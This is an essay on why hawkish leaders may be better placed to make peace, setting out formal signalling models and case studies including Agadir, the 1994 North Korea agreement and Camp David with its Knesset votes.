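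Even when the condition holds, the unlikely party has the advantage only for drastic policies. A party's chance of carrying out a policy is its chance of proposing it multiplied by its chance of then winning the election. When the policies are moderate, doves are more likely than hawks to carry out soft ones. But a dovish government's chances of re-election fall as its policy becomes softer, while a hawkish government's chances rise.

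Suppose that doves propose full withdrawal from a disputed territory in 4% of their terms in office and hawks in 1%, and that doves who propose it win 10% of the time and hawks 80%. Doves then carry out a withdrawal in 0.4% of their terms and hawks in 0.8%. Doves who propose even more drastic policies have no chance of winning, so only hawks can carry those policies out. Since both parties propose such policies only in extreme circumstances, Cukierman and Tommasi conclude that reversals must be rare. Among policies that either party could carry out, they expect reversals more often when the parties are closer together, care more about office, or have a better idea of where the median voter stands.

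Cukierman and Tommasi also set out a version with a referendum in place of an election. Circumstances can favour concessions, favour toughness or, in ordinary times, favour neither. The two exceptional cases each have probability *p*, which must be less than one third. The leader's bias must be strong enough to decide the proposal in ordinary times, but weak enough for exceptional circumstances to override it. A hawk then proposes concessions only when circumstances favour them, so voters believe the hawk completely and approve. A dove also proposes concessions in ordinary times, so voters put the probability that circumstances favour concessions at p/(1 − p). If *p* is 0.2, that probability is only 0.25, and voters reject the proposal.

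Voters discount a dove's call for peace because doves call for it whether or not it is available, so the dove loses the vote even when it is. Voters discount a hawk's call for a tougher policy for the same reason, which means no leader is credible on everything.

Cukierman and Tommasi give Begin and Sadat as examples, and include Nixon only by "stretching the application". Most of their evidence concerns free-market reform in Latin America, where Carlos Menem, a president from Argentina's populist Peronist party, privatised state companies after his centrist predecessor Raúl Alfonsín had tried with little success. They also cite a study of 13 market reforms in which right-wing governments were responsible for only three, two of them military dictatorships. That count leaves out governments that tried and failed, so it can't show which kind of government was better at reform. Cukierman and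 Tommasi themselves mention Margaret Thatcher as a leader who made large changes entirely in keeping with her reputation.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, model a different gap in voters' knowledge. Politicians know whether people disagree about a policy because they have different information or because they have different values, but voters do not. If the cause is different information, people could all agree if they knew the facts. Whether inspectors could catch a rival cheating on an arms treaty is mostly a question of this kind. Facts can't resolve a disagreement over values, such as whether a country should ever give up a holy city.

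In Cowen and Sutter's account, voters are trying to work out whether a disagreement is about values or information. If a left-wing president recommends a left-wing policy, right-wing voters cannot tell whether the facts support it or the president merely has left-wing values. If a right-wing president who shares their values recommends it, they can infer that the issue depends on information and that the information favours the policy. Cukierman and Tommasi's voters are instead trying to work out how far circumstances have changed, and they compare a binding promise with what the other party would probably do. Cowen and Sutter's result can hold without a binding promise if voters judge a president by how the policy turned out, because a president who expects this has a reason to choose a policy that will work.

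The distinction limits what a hawk can achieve. In the Marginal Revolution post *Candidate selection in an “only Nixon can go to China” world* (2013), Tyler Cowen wrote that many foreign policy hawks could come to see the opening to China as a better way to defeat communism. But he doubted that any signal would persuade elderly Americans to move money from their own health insurance to preschools for poor children. By this reasoning, hawks should have the largest advantage when their supporters share a goal with the doves and disagree only about how to reach it. Cowen also warned party loyalists that a committed ideologue is the politician best able to betray them, as William F. Buckley and his allies could have said of Nixon in 1971.

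A blogger at Econlib, an economics site, objected that the same pattern can appear when voters learn nothing and the policy is foolish. If the party that usually favours a foolish policy proposes it, the other party objects so loudly that the policy fails. The policy has its best chance when the other party proposes it, because its usual critics then support it. The Harvard Crimson mocked this kind of opposition in a parody in which a defeated Nixon snipes at President Humphrey's trip to Beijing.

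Menem's reforms fit either explanation. Trade unions tied to the Peronists put up some of the fiercest resistance to Alfonsín, and they may have opposed a Peronist president less whether or not anyone thought his policies were wise. Policy results could help separate the explanations. If voters are learning from unlikely proposals, the policies that hawks and doves adopt against type should turn out better than average. There is no reason to expect that if the critics have merely gone quiet.

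### Testing the assumptions

Leaders probably know more than voters about a rival's intentions, because intelligence services report to the head of government and not to the public. But this advantage matters less once the public has made up its mind. Crean traces how informed opinion on China changed before mass opinion did, and by May 1971 seven in ten Americans wanted friendlier relations. If voters in the worked example begin with a belief of 0.7 instead of 0.4, a proposal from the hawk raises it to 0.97 and one from the dove raises it to 0.79. Most people would probably support a deal at either figure, so a dove could also have won support for one. The comparison suggests that Nixon's reputation mattered more for the minority who still had doubts, although a poll result is not a probability.

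Policy reversals can occur even when the opposition knows as much as the government. Martinelli and Matsui (2002), in *Policy Reversals and Electoral Competition with Privately Informed Parties*, assume that both parties know which policies would be good for voters, and that voters learn from both parties' platforms. Whenever the platforms reveal what the parties know, the left-wing party's policies in office are to the right of the right-wing party's.

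Politicians who know more also may not act on what they know. Fishman and Klunover, in *To act or not to Act?*, model an incumbent who can take costly action to prevent a possible disaster. In their model, competent incumbents use their private information only if voters judge them purely by the outcome, not by what the action seems to reveal about them. That supports Cowen and Sutter's emphasis on retrospective voting, but the condition is hard to meet, because voters who watch for a hawk to act out of character are judging the politician as well as the outcome.

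The assumption that voters know a leader's type is weaker. Alesina and Cukierman showed that politicians often do better by keeping their preferences vague, so a leader's reputation may be less exact than the labels "hawk" and "dove" suggest. Suppose the voters in the worked example see a 70% chance that their leader is a hawk and a 30% chance that the leader is secretly a dove. A peace proposal now raises their belief that peace is wise to only 0.69, compared with 0.89 before. It also lowers their confidence that the leader is a hawk from 70% to 46%. So a hawk who proposes peace weakens the reputation that made the proposal convincing. The Republican who defended Nixon's trip to party audiences in 1972 evidently understood this danger, because he assured them that Nixon's basic philosophy had not changed.

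In Cukierman and Tommasi's election model, the hawk's advantage depends on voters knowing roughly, but not exactly, where a leader stands. If they knew each party's exact position, including ε, they could work out the circumstances from any proposal, and a dove's proposal would be as informative as a hawk's.

A hawk may also propose peace for reasons other than its merits. If voters suspect that an unpopular hawk wants a summit for the television coverage, they will raise their estimate of how often that hawk would propose an unwise peace. In the worked example, raising it from 0.05 to 0.3 cuts their belief that the proposed peace is wise to 0.57, not much higher than for a dove. Leaders face a similar problem with biased advisers, who may not tell them the truth. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) finds that a leader may shut out a like-minded adviser to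 keep a better-informed but biased one truthful, but will replace the biased one if the bias grows too strong.

The most doubtful assumption is that politicians have to do what they promised. Cukierman and Tommasi apply it only to the governing party, arguing that its reputation makes changing course harder for it than for the opposition. Martinelli and Matsui's model, in the 1998 draft of *Policy Reversals*, binds both parties to their platforms. Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, objects that without such a commitment, voters persuaded by a hawk might elect a dove to make peace.

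Suppose a hawkish president announces in the spring of an election year that a treaty with the country's main rival would be wise, and voters believe it. In the autumn, they choose between a president who came to the idea reluctantly and an opponent who has wanted such a treaty for years. If the president's promise is binding, they may still prefer the hawk's cautious treaty to whatever the dove would sign. If it isn't, the president can return to a tougher policy after winning. In Cukierman and Tommasi's terms, good news about the chances of peace would then shift the median voter and both parties' policies by the same amount. The president would therefore have convinced voters of the opponent's case for a treaty without giving any of them a reason to switch to the hawk.

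The objection has less force when the hawk acts before the election. Nixon visited Beijing and signed the communiqué more than eight months before the November 1972 election, so voters could judge what he had done. They did not choose his more dovish opponent, George McGovern, to continue the opening, though they had many other reasons for their choice. But few agreements are complete when they are signed. Nixon had left formal relations with China for later, so voters who wanted the opening to continue had to trust that he wanted it too. Schultz therefore built a model in which leaders cannot make binding promises, so a hawk cooperates after the election only if he finds it worthwhile.

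## When a hawk has reason to seek peace, and whether the deal lasts

Schultz models two states that distrust each other and get two chances to cooperate. One state holds an election between the first chance and the second. Its voters draw conclusions about the rival and their own politicians from how the two states treat each other, rather than relying on their leader to tell them whether peace is wise. They treat a hawk's peace proposal as evidence about the hawk, whereas voters in Cukierman and Tommasi's model treat it as evidence about circumstances. A hawk who wants to look reasonable can therefore have a selfish reason to propose peace.

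### Two parties, four factions and a rival

The home state has a Hawk party and a Dove party, each with a moderate and an extreme faction. Voters and the rival state can see which party governs, but not which faction controls it. Extreme hawks are hard-liners, who would rather exploit the other side's cooperation than return it. Extreme doves are soft-liners, who would rather be exploited than suffer mutual conflict. Moderates in both parties cooperate if the other side does and defect if it doesn't. Defecting might mean arming, making threats or breaking an agreement.

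The rival state has no parties or elections. It is either a moderate or a hard-liner, and the home state doesn't know which. Trust, written *q*, is the probability that the rival is a moderate.

In the first period, the home government decides whether to cooperate and the rival responds. Voters then choose between the parties. In the second period, the rival moves first and the winner of the election responds. The game then ends, and promises made before the election bind no one, so the winner chooses the response it likes best.

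Each state receives *r* if both cooperate, *t* if it exploits the other, *w* if both defect and 0 if the other exploits it. Whenever a state defects, it also adds its own hawkishness, *h*, which is negative for a government that hates confrontation. As an illustration, let r be 10, t be 7 and w be 3:

| Outcome | Payoff | Moderate (h = 0) | Hard-liner (h = 5) | Soft-liner (h = −5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
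| Both cooperate | r | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | t + h | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Both defect | w + h | 3 | 8 | −2 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, anyone whose hawkishness is above 3 is a hard-liner, because their payoff from exploitation is then more than 10. Anyone below −3 is a soft-liner, because their payoff from mutual conflict is then less than 0. Moderates lie in between. A hard-liner above 7 prefers even mutual conflict to mutual cooperation, so nothing the home state does can win their cooperation.

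### What the rival wants to know

Suppose that in the second period the election has put a Dove in office and the rival is a hard-liner with a hawkishness of 5. If the rival cooperates, it gets 10, since both kinds of Dove will cooperate in return. If it defects, it gets 12 against a soft-liner, who gives way, but only 8 against a moderate, who retaliates. When the Dove is a moderate with probability *p*, defecting is worth 8p + 12(1 − p) on average. That equals 10 when p is 0.5, so the rival cooperates only if the Dove is at least 50% likely to be a moderate.

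A Hawk in office poses the opposite danger, because a hard-line hawk will exploit a rival that cooperates. If p is the probability that the Hawk is a moderate, the same rival now gets 10p on average from cooperating and a certain 8 from defecting, so it cooperates only if p is at least 0.8. A moderate rival with a hawkishness of 0 gets only 3 from conflict, so it cooperates with a Hawk if p is at least 0.3, and with any Dove.

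Governments of both parties therefore benefit if the rival believes they are moderate. To convince the rival, a Hawk has to show that it would return cooperation, while a Dove has to show that it would punish defection.

### Who makes the first offer

Suppose trust is low, with q at 0.2. If there were only one period, a moderate leader of either party would not make an offer, because offering would bring 10 with probability 0.2, or 2 on average, and not offering would bring 3.

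The second period can make an offer worthwhile for a moderate hawk. If hard-line hawks never make offers, a hawk who makes one must be a moderate. Afterwards even the hard-line rival with a hawkishness of 5 will cooperate, since it gets 10 from cooperating and only 8 from fighting. The moderate hawk can thus expect 2 in the first period and 10 in the second, for a total of 12. A hawk who makes no offer looks like a hard-liner and gets 3 in each period, for a total of 6. These totals assume that the hawk keeps office either way.

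A hard-line hawk might imitate the moderate and make an offer to exploit the rival later. With a hawkishness of 5, this hawk would expect 2 from the offer and 12 from the betrayal, a total of 14, compared with 16 from two periods of open conflict, and so would be worse off imitating the moderate. Imitation would become worthwhile if trust rose above 0.4, because the offer would then be less of a sacrifice. A hawk's offer is informative partly because hawks dislike making offers to rivals they distrust.

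The election gives a moderate hawk another reason to offer peace. Suppose the median voter has a hawkishness of 0 and thinks the governing Hawk is equally likely to be a hard-liner or a moderate. At a trust level of 0.2, that voter expects a second-period payoff of only 4.1 from keeping the Hawk in office. If the Hawk has proved to be a moderate, the expected payoff rises to 10, the highest possible. Being cheated by the rival doesn't undo this gain, because the offer has already shown voters that the Hawk is a moderate.

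A moderate dove faces the reverse problem. If soft-line doves always make offers, a dove who refuses must be a moderate, and the rival will cooperate after the election. Refusing brings 3 now and 10 later, or 13 in all. A moderate dove who makes an offer looks like a soft-liner. If hard-line rivals exploit the offer at once, it brings 2 now and, even if the dove keeps office, 4.4 later. Moderate doves who would like peace therefore begin with confrontation because they expect it to make peace possible later.

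These incentives depend on how bad a continued standoff would be. If *w* is 6 instead of 3, a moderate hawk gets 12 from two periods of deadlock. Making an offer would bring only 8.8, partly because the hard-line rival now earns 11 from conflict and won't cooperate even with a proven moderate. Moderates of both parties then make no offers, so only soft-line doves do.

Schultz's main prediction is therefore that when trust is low and continued conflict is damaging, the leader most likely to begin cooperation is a moderate from the more hawkish party. Such a leader would have a reason to act if an arms race were straining the budget or soldiers kept dying at a border, but might not if the standoff were cold and stable.

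### Why a hawk's deal should last longer

Schultz also finds that doves are better at getting a rival to cooperate in the short run, but that cooperation is most likely to last if a hawk began it. The reason is what a hard-line rival can gain by pretending to be honest.

Suppose such a rival, again with a hawkishness of 5, receives an offer from a moderate hawk. If it exploits the offer, it gets 12 now and still gets 10 from cooperating in the second period, for a total of 22, compared with 20 if it returns the offer and cooperates in both periods. Since good behaviour now wouldn't make this hawk any easier to exploit later, the rival cheats at once. Only moderate rivals return the hawk's offer, and when they do, both sides learn that their partner is honest.

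When a soft-line dove makes an offer, a hard-line rival can gain more by waiting to cheat. If the rival exploits the offer immediately, it gets 12, but voters replace the dove with a hawk and the rival gets only 8 from the conflict that follows, for a total of 20. If it reciprocates, it gets 10, and if the dove wins re-election, it can cheat then and get 12, for a total of 22.

Voters can see this coming. If every hard-line rival returned a dove's offer, its return would tell them nothing, and at a trust of 0.2 they would elect the hawk anyway. Hard-liners would then have no reason to wait. The outcome is a mixture in which some of them cheat early, some wait, and voters only sometimes keep the dove. If voters think the Hawk opposition has an even chance of being moderate, one hard-line rival in eight returns the offer, and half of the doves whose offers are returned win re-election. These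 figures also assume that soft-liners dislike conflict too much to refuse even once. For 100 offers of each kind, the results are:

| | Moderate hawk's offers | Soft-line dove's offers |
|---|---|---|
| Returned by moderate rivals | 20 | 20 |
| Returned by hard-line rivals | 0 | 10 |
| All returned offers | 20 | 30 |
| Cooperation in both periods | 20 | 15 |

Rivals reciprocate more of the dove's offers than the hawk's, but only half of the resulting cooperation survives the election. In ten of the fifteen failures, the dove had attracted a rival who was a hard-liner all along. In the other five, voters replaced the dove with a hard-line hawk, who then cheated an honest rival.

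Schultz's claim about durability is thus mostly about which rivals agree to cooperate. Signing a deal with a hawk does not make a given rival more honest, and if the rival is certain to be a moderate, a dove does not risk a partner who agrees in bad faith.

Willy Brandt, a dove, signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland as West German chancellor in 1970. Many conservatives opposed the treaties, but the conservative government that took office in 1982 kept them. Jimmy Carter's recognition of Beijing also lasted under a hawkish successor, but that case fits Schultz's claim better because Nixon had begun the cooperation.

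### Caillaux and the Agadir crisis

Schultz gives the example of Joseph Caillaux, a French prime minister who wanted an accommodation with Germany. In July 1911, days after he took office, Germany sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir to challenge France's growing control of the country. Caillaux negotiated a settlement, which the two governments signed on 4 November. According to *Franco-German Treaty*, a newspaper cable from Paris, Germany recognised a full French protectorate in Morocco and received a large part of the French Congo. Both governments agreed to send disputes over the treaty to arbitration.

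Caillaux lost office within ten weeks. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1912) describes the Senate committee hearing that brought him down. Caillaux declared on his honour that nobody had negotiated with Germany independently of the foreign minister, Justin de Selves. Georges Clemenceau, a fiercely anti-German senator, pressed de Selves to say whether he had known of all the talks. De Selves refused to answer, torn between telling the truth and standing by the cabinet. Clemenceau said that de Selves had already told him "the contrary" in private. De Selves resigned, and the government fell.

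The treaty itself survived. The committee backed it 16 to 2, and in February the full Senate approved it 212 to 42, as the Evening Post's *French & German Relations* (1912) reported from Paris. Clemenceau voted against it in committee, and in the Senate debate he condemned the loss of the Congo and rejected any rapprochement. By then the prime minister was Raymond Poincaré, who was much more suspicious of Germany.

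Caillaux's case is therefore better evidence that peacemaking is politically dangerous for a dove than that a dove's deals collapse. Even the danger is hard to attribute to dovishness alone, because the two charges The Spectator set out against him were both about secrecy. As finance minister in the previous government, he had discussed a railway through the Congo and Cameroon with the German embassy without the prime minister's knowledge. As prime minister, he was accused of bypassing his foreign minister, his ambassador in Berlin and the president. Nixon and Kissinger also bypassed their own diplomats to reach Beijing, and it did Nixon little harm. A hawk might have survived the same discovery in Paris, because fewer people would have suspected him of giving things away. But senators, not voters, brought Caillaux down, so his fall is only indirect evidence about the election in the model.

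### Clinton's agreement with North Korea

Schultz's other illustration, Bill Clinton's 1994 agreement with North Korea, looks more like the case in the model where a rival cooperates first and cheats later. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, North Korea would freeze a working reactor and a plutonium plant at Yongbyon and stop building two larger reactors. In return, an international consortium would supply two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until those reactors were finished. The two governments also promised to move towards normal relations.

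The two governments signed on 21 October 1994. Less than three weeks later, Republicans won both houses of Congress, and a hawkish majority controlled the agreement's funding for the rest of Clinton's presidency. In October 1998, the arms control specialists Cirincione and Wolfsthal (1998) complained that Congress was reluctant to provide $35 million for the oil, even though the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the agreement. They blamed ideological disputes.

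George W. Bush, a Republican, took office in 2001. In October 2002 American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, a second route to a bomb. North Korea at first denied the admission. The consortium stopped the oil in November. By January 2003 North Korea had announced that it would restart its frozen facilities, expelled the international inspectors and declared that it was leaving the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. The Congressional Research Service (2003) listed ending the 1994 agreement as a main element of Bush's policy that month. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* quotes Bush as saying in March that the United States had honoured its side of the agreement and North Korea had not.

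The timing of the North Korean case fits Schultz's model badly. In the model, North Korea would be a hard-liner that accepted a dove's offer and prepared to exploit it. But voters chose Bush two years before the enrichment programme became public, so they cannot have been punishing the Democrats for it. It is also unclear whether North Korea was a hard-liner from the start. The consortium had promised the first reactor for 2003, but the Arms Control Association notes that it was unlikely to run before 2008. A moderate government that had come to doubt American promises might also have looked for a second route to a bomb. In January 2003 the Congressional Research Service thought that North Korea mainly wanted to force Washington into new negotiations, though it also saw a possible intention to produce weapons openly.

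Hostility within the new American government also helped to end the agreement. John Bolton, a senior State Department official, later wrote that the intelligence on enrichment was "the hammer I had been looking for". The collapse resembles those caused by a hard-line successor in the worked example, except that here the rival, North Korea, had been cheating. The agreement still froze plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, and Thomas Hubbard, a former ambassador to South Korea, estimated that without it North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003.

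### Where the model stops applying

The main result assumes low trust, and without it the hawk has no special role. If *q* is 0.9, a moderate expects 9 from making an offer in the first period and 3 from refusing, so moderates in both parties have a good reason to offer before considering their reputations. Such trust would be unusual between long-standing rivals, as American fears of a Chinese trick in 1971 suggest. But in a quarrel where most people think the other side would keep its word, the model gives little reason to wait for a hawk.

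The model also assumes that some hawks are moderates. If hard-liners control the Hawk party, its leaders refuse every first offer when trust is low, however costly the conflict becomes. If 10% of hawkish governments were moderate and 30% of dovish ones were soft-line, doves would make three times as many first offers as hawks, although a larger share of the cooperation they began would fail. The prediction that a moderate hawk goes first therefore depends on who controls each party as well as on the incentives. Observers usually have trouble establishing who is in control beforehand, and if they label the factions afterwards, they can make the model fit any history.

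Factions in the model are also fixed, whereas real governments replace officials and change their positions. George W. Bush, who had abandoned Clinton's agreement with North Korea, accepted a new one in February 2007, two months after Bolton left the government. A critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea pact marks major shift for Bush* said that Bush had rejected virtually the same deal in 2002, when North Korea's programme was much less dangerous. His secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, replied that the United States now had more leverage. North Korea had tested its first nuclear device the previous October, so continued conflict had also become more dangerous, which in the model gives a moderate hawk a reason to seek peace. We therefore can't tell from the timing whether the deal came from a change of faction or a change in circumstances.

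Bush was in his second term and could not run again, so any electoral reward would have gone to his party. Schultz's model allows for this because its voters choose between parties, but a president who cannot run again may care less about the party's prospects than the model requires. The model applies even less well to leaders who face no competitive election. Goldfien points out that the theoretical work on hawks and peace assumes electoral accountability, the power of voters to reward or remove a leader, and that most international rivalries include at least one leader who is not subject to it. In Schultz's model, the rival is a single actor with a fixed character and no public to persuade.

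Bush's agreement also counts against the claim about durability, because it lasted about a quarter as long as the 1994 agreement, which a dove made. North Korea did reciprocate for a time, shutting down Yongbyon in 2007 and blowing up the reactor's cooling tower the next year. The two sides then disagreed over how inspectors would verify what North Korea had declared. In April 2009, three months after Bush left office, North Korea expelled the inspectors again, and in May it tested a second bomb.

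## The leader on the other side: Camp David and the end of the Cold War

Democracies are almost never military rivals, so a democratic leader who makes peace with a rival is usually dealing with an autocrat. Goldfien argues that a hawk's credibility matters where voters can punish a leader, and that a dove's motivation matters more where they can't. He expects peace to come most easily when a democratic hawk faces an autocratic dove, and his two examples are Begin with Sadat and Reagan with Gorbachev.

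### Voters, dictators and generals

Goldfien sorts leaders into four groups. Among leaders of democracies, he rates a hawk's advantage in making peace as high and a dove's as low. Among autocrats, he rates the dove's advantage as high and the hawk's as low. He is describing odds, so a single democratic dove who makes peace, such as Willy Brandt, does not refute him. If the ratings are right, case histories should show four things:

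- In a democracy, a hawk has more freedom than a dove to pursue peace and can win the public over to it.
- In an autocracy, a dove has little fear of the public, makes bold offers and pushes hard-liners out of the government.
- Leaders who negotiate with a democracy prefer to face a hawk, who can get a deal accepted at home.
- Leaders who negotiate with an autocracy prefer to face a dove, who sincerely wants a deal and whose friendliness makes it easier for them to sell the deal to their own voters.

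Goldfien thinks this is why Israel made peace in the 1990s with Jordan's dovish King Hussein but not with Syria's hawkish president, Hafez al-Assad. The comparison is imperfect because Israel would have had to give up far more land to satisfy Syria.

Many dictators do answer to somebody, such as a party committee or an army command. Goldfien doubts that this restores the hawk's advantage. Unlike voters, the generals and officials who could remove a dictator usually know about as much as the dictator, who often relies on them for information. They can judge for themselves whether peace is wise, so they learn nothing new from a hawk's recommendation.

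That reply deals only with the explanation based on information. A hawk may also succeed because the usual critics of such deals, who can include well-informed generals, keep quiet. Facts won't change the minds of generals who oppose a treaty because it would shrink their budgets or because they hate the rival, but they might still go along with a leader they regard as one of their own. Goldfien's two cases offer some evidence on this, because the political scientist Jessica Weeks classes Gorbachev as a dictator whom elites could constrain and Sadat as one whom they could not.

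### Sadat goes to Jerusalem

Menachem Begin had led the Irgun, a Jewish underground army that fought British rule in Palestine, and then spent most of three decades in opposition. When he became prime minister in 1977, Time called him a "superhawk", and the CIA expected a "major shift" in Israeli policy, according to an analysis that Goldfien quotes. Begin had campaigned on a promise not to give up an inch of land without a peace agreement. That promise left him free to trade land for a treaty, such as Egypt's Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had held since the 1967 war.

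Anwar Sadat became president of Egypt in 1970, when Gamal Abdel Nasser died. At Nasser's funeral he told the American representative that all he wanted was peace. A few months later he surprised two American diplomats with a detailed proposal for an accord that would reopen the Suez Canal. No agreement followed, and in October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel without warning.

In September 1977 Sadat secretly sent his deputy prime minister to Morocco to meet Moshe Dayan, Begin's foreign minister. On 9 November he announced that he was willing to go to Jerusalem, and ten days later he landed in Israel, where he addressed the Knesset, the Israeli parliament. The visit surprised President Carter, who had been trying to assemble all the parties to the conflict at a conference in Geneva. Israel's chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, warned publicly that the visit might be a trick like the one before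 the 1973 war. After talking to Sadat, Begin and other senior Israelis said they believed he was sincere.

Goldfien has some evidence that Sadat valued Begin's reputation. Henry Kissinger recalled that Sadat thought a strong Israeli leader would make peace and an affable one would not. In January 1979 the New York Times reported that Begin's hard-line credentials had encouraged Sadat to think he could bring Israelis round. Both accounts appeared after the breakthrough, when people could already explain it with the proverb about Nixon. Better evidence comes from 1975, when nobody expected Begin to win. Sadat complained to the American ambassador that Israel lacked a leader who could guide the public. But he was asking for a strong leader, and a dove with a large majority might have suited him just as well.

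Begin answered the visit with a plan to withdraw from most of Sinai and give the Palestinians limited self-rule. He took it to Sadat at Ismailia, on the Suez Canal, that December. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency report *Knesset Approves Begin Plan by 64-8*, Begin nearly walked out of those talks twice, first when Sadat asked him to commit to a complete withdrawal and again when Sadat wanted a declaration hinting that Israel would accept a Palestinian state. The Knesset approved the plan by 64 votes to 8, with 40 members abstaining, most of them from the opposition Labor Party.

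### Thirteen days at Camp David

By the summer of 1978 the talks had stalled, and Carter invited Begin and Sadat to Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland, where they stayed from 5 to 17 September. The two disliked each other so much that they rarely met, so Carter carried proposals from one cabin to the other and talked each of them out of leaving. On the tenth day they were still deadlocked over the Israeli settlements in Sinai and over the West Bank of the Jordan, which Israel had also occupied in 1967. Carter supported Sadat on the settlements and accepted much vaguer terms for the West Bank.

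Sinai had 18 settlements with about 4,000 residents, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Israeli Parliament Approves Camp David Peace Accords*. Begin later told the Knesset how he came to give them up, in a speech translated in Jewish Virtual Library's *Statement at the Close of the Debate on the Camp David Agreements* (1978). He said that Carter twice tried to persuade Sadat to let the settlements stay, and that Sadat answered that he could not go home with such a deal because "the Egyptian people will not accept that".

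Begin made a similar plea. The Knesset had approved a government programme that kept the settlements in place, and he told the Americans that Israeli ministers were "the servants of the Knesset and not its rulers". He would therefore let the Knesset decide on Sadat's demand rather than accept or refuse it himself.

Sadat's answer counts against the theory that an autocrat can ignore the public. It reached the Knesset third-hand, through Carter and then Begin, and Sadat may have exaggerated his difficulties with the public to get better terms. But this could work only if the other leaders thought Egyptian opinion could hurt him.

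Begin also told the Knesset that if the talks had collapsed over the settlements, Israel would have taken all the blame in America, in Europe and among Jews abroad. By this account, Carter's pressure did much to produce the agreement, but Goldfien's theory does not include a mediator. The United States later agreed to help build two airbases in the Negev desert to replace the ones Israel was leaving in Sinai. Begin gave Carter generous credit at the signing in Washington on 17 September, where he proposed renaming the conference after him, as the Begin Center's *Signing of the Camp David Accords* (1978) records.

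The two leaders signed two documents. One set out the terms of a peace treaty, which they hoped to complete within three months. The other promised the inhabitants of the West Bank and Gaza "full autonomy" for a five-year transitional period, during which Israel, Egypt, Jordan and elected Palestinian representatives would negotiate the final status of the territories.

### The votes in the Knesset

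Begin first planned separate votes on the accords and the settlements. Israeli newspapers accused him of taking credit for the peace and leaving the unpleasant work to others, so he put both questions into one resolution. The Knesset's resolution, reproduced in Center for Israel Education's *September 28, 1978*, approved the accords and authorised the government to move the settlers out once a complete treaty was in writing.

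The revolt came from Begin's own bloc, Likud, an alliance of parties that included Herut, which he had founded, and the smaller La'am. The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily Cable* (1978) reported on 27 September that Herut was divided and that both of La'am's ministers were threatening to vote against him. Many members feared that removing settlers from Sinai would set a precedent for the West Bank and for the Golan Heights, which Israel had taken from Syria. Removing them would also break a Zionist principle that Jews never abandon land they have settled.

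The Knesset debate lasted more than 17 hours. JTA's *Emotional All-day Debate in Knesset Focuses on Fate of Sinai Settlements* reports that the parties let their members vote freely, but that Begin said he would resign if most of Likud did not support him. Moshe Arens, the Likud chairman of the foreign affairs committee, said that removing the settlements would take a brick out of the nation's defences. Another Likud member, Moshe Shamir, shouted "I do not trust you" at Begin.

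Shimon Peres, who led Labor, thought Israel had conceded too much but said his party would vote for the accords because the alternative was worse. Abba Eban, a former Labor foreign minister, thought the achievement outweighed the concessions. The Knesset approved the accords on 28 September by 84 votes to 19, with 17 abstentions, according to Time's *The Camp David agreements pass one hurdle, but problems lie ahead*.

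The table compares the votes against the accords with those against the final treaty six months later. The September figures come from the Jewish Virtual Library, whose breakdown by party leaves out one of the 19 opponents. The March figures come from JTA's *Begin Congratulates Sadat on His Peace Move After Knesset Votes 95-18*.

| Party | Against the accords, September 1978 | Against the treaty, March 1979 |
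|---|---|---|
| Likud | 6 | 7 |
| National Religious Party (coalition) | 3 | 4 |
| Other coalition parties | 1 | 2 |
| Labor | 4 | 0 |
| Communists | 4 | 5 |
| Missing from the breakdown | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 18 |

At least nine more Likud members abstained in September, so about a third of the bloc's 45 members refused to support their own prime minister. One of the abstainers, the trade minister Yigael Hurvitz, resigned from the cabinet. Begin complained in his speech that abstainers wanted him and a few other ministers to remove the settlements while they kept their own consciences clean. Labor's support had made the result almost certain, so they could abstain with little risk of changing it.

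On these numbers, Begin did not persuade the politicians closest to him in outlook, but his position as prime minister kept most of Likud from voting no. If a Labor prime minister had brought home the same accords and Begin had led all of Likud against them, nearly 30 votes in favour and nine abstentions would have become votes against. The accords would then have had about 55 supporters and 57 opponents, even if all other parties' members had voted as before. This estimate is rough, and Labor's own rebels might have stayed loyal to a Labor leader, but it suggests that a hawk's value in the Knesset lay in keeping his own side from opposing the deal. That effect doesn't depend on anyone learning anything from his change of mind.

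There is more evidence of persuasion among the public. The CIA (1978) put Begin's approval at about 78% after the summit, more than 15 points higher than in late August. Goldfien cites a poll in which 75% supported the accords. He also quotes the Israeli political scientist Yaacov Bar-Siman-Tov, who thought people reasoned that if Begin "had accepted such concessions, then indeed there must be no other choice". Begin encouraged that reasoning when he told the Knesset that he loved every settler, that three of the Sinai settlements belonged to the youth movement he had joined at sixteen, and that he had still seen no alternative. A Labor leader could not have made this argument as convincingly. But Sadat's visit had also changed what Israelis thought of Egypt, and the polls can't separate its effect from that of Begin's reputation.

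The treaty took six months to finish instead of the planned three, and Carter flew to Cairo and Jerusalem in March 1979 to settle the last disputes. Israel agreed to withdraw its soldiers and civilians from Sinai, and Egypt agreed to normal relations and to let Israeli ships use the Suez Canal. The Knesset debated the treaty for 28 hours and approved it 95 to 18. The agriculture minister, Ariel Sharon, had opposed it in cabinet that week but voted for it in the Knesset. The former Labor prime minister Yitzhak Rabin praised Begin's personal achievement.

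The peace treaty brought Begin little lasting electoral gain. In the election of June 1981, Likud gained three seats and Labor gained fifteen, leaving Begin in office with 48 seats to Labor's 47. Two of his rebels helped found Tehiya, a new party to his right, which won three seats. The result is a poor measure of what Israelis thought of the peace, because other issues also concerned them by then, including very high inflation.

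### What Begin kept

Begin gave up all of Sinai and almost nothing on the West Bank. To win approval for the accords, Dayan assured the Knesset that they contained no promise of a Palestinian state and that Israeli troops would remain in the West Bank, according to the Center for Israel Education's *Remarks by Foreign Minister Moshe Dayan at the Knesset*. Begin said he had agreed to stop building new settlements there for only three months, whereas Carter had understood the freeze to last as long as the autonomy talks. In the treaty debate, Begin declared that Israel would never return to its 1967 borders, divide Jerusalem or accept a Palestinian state.

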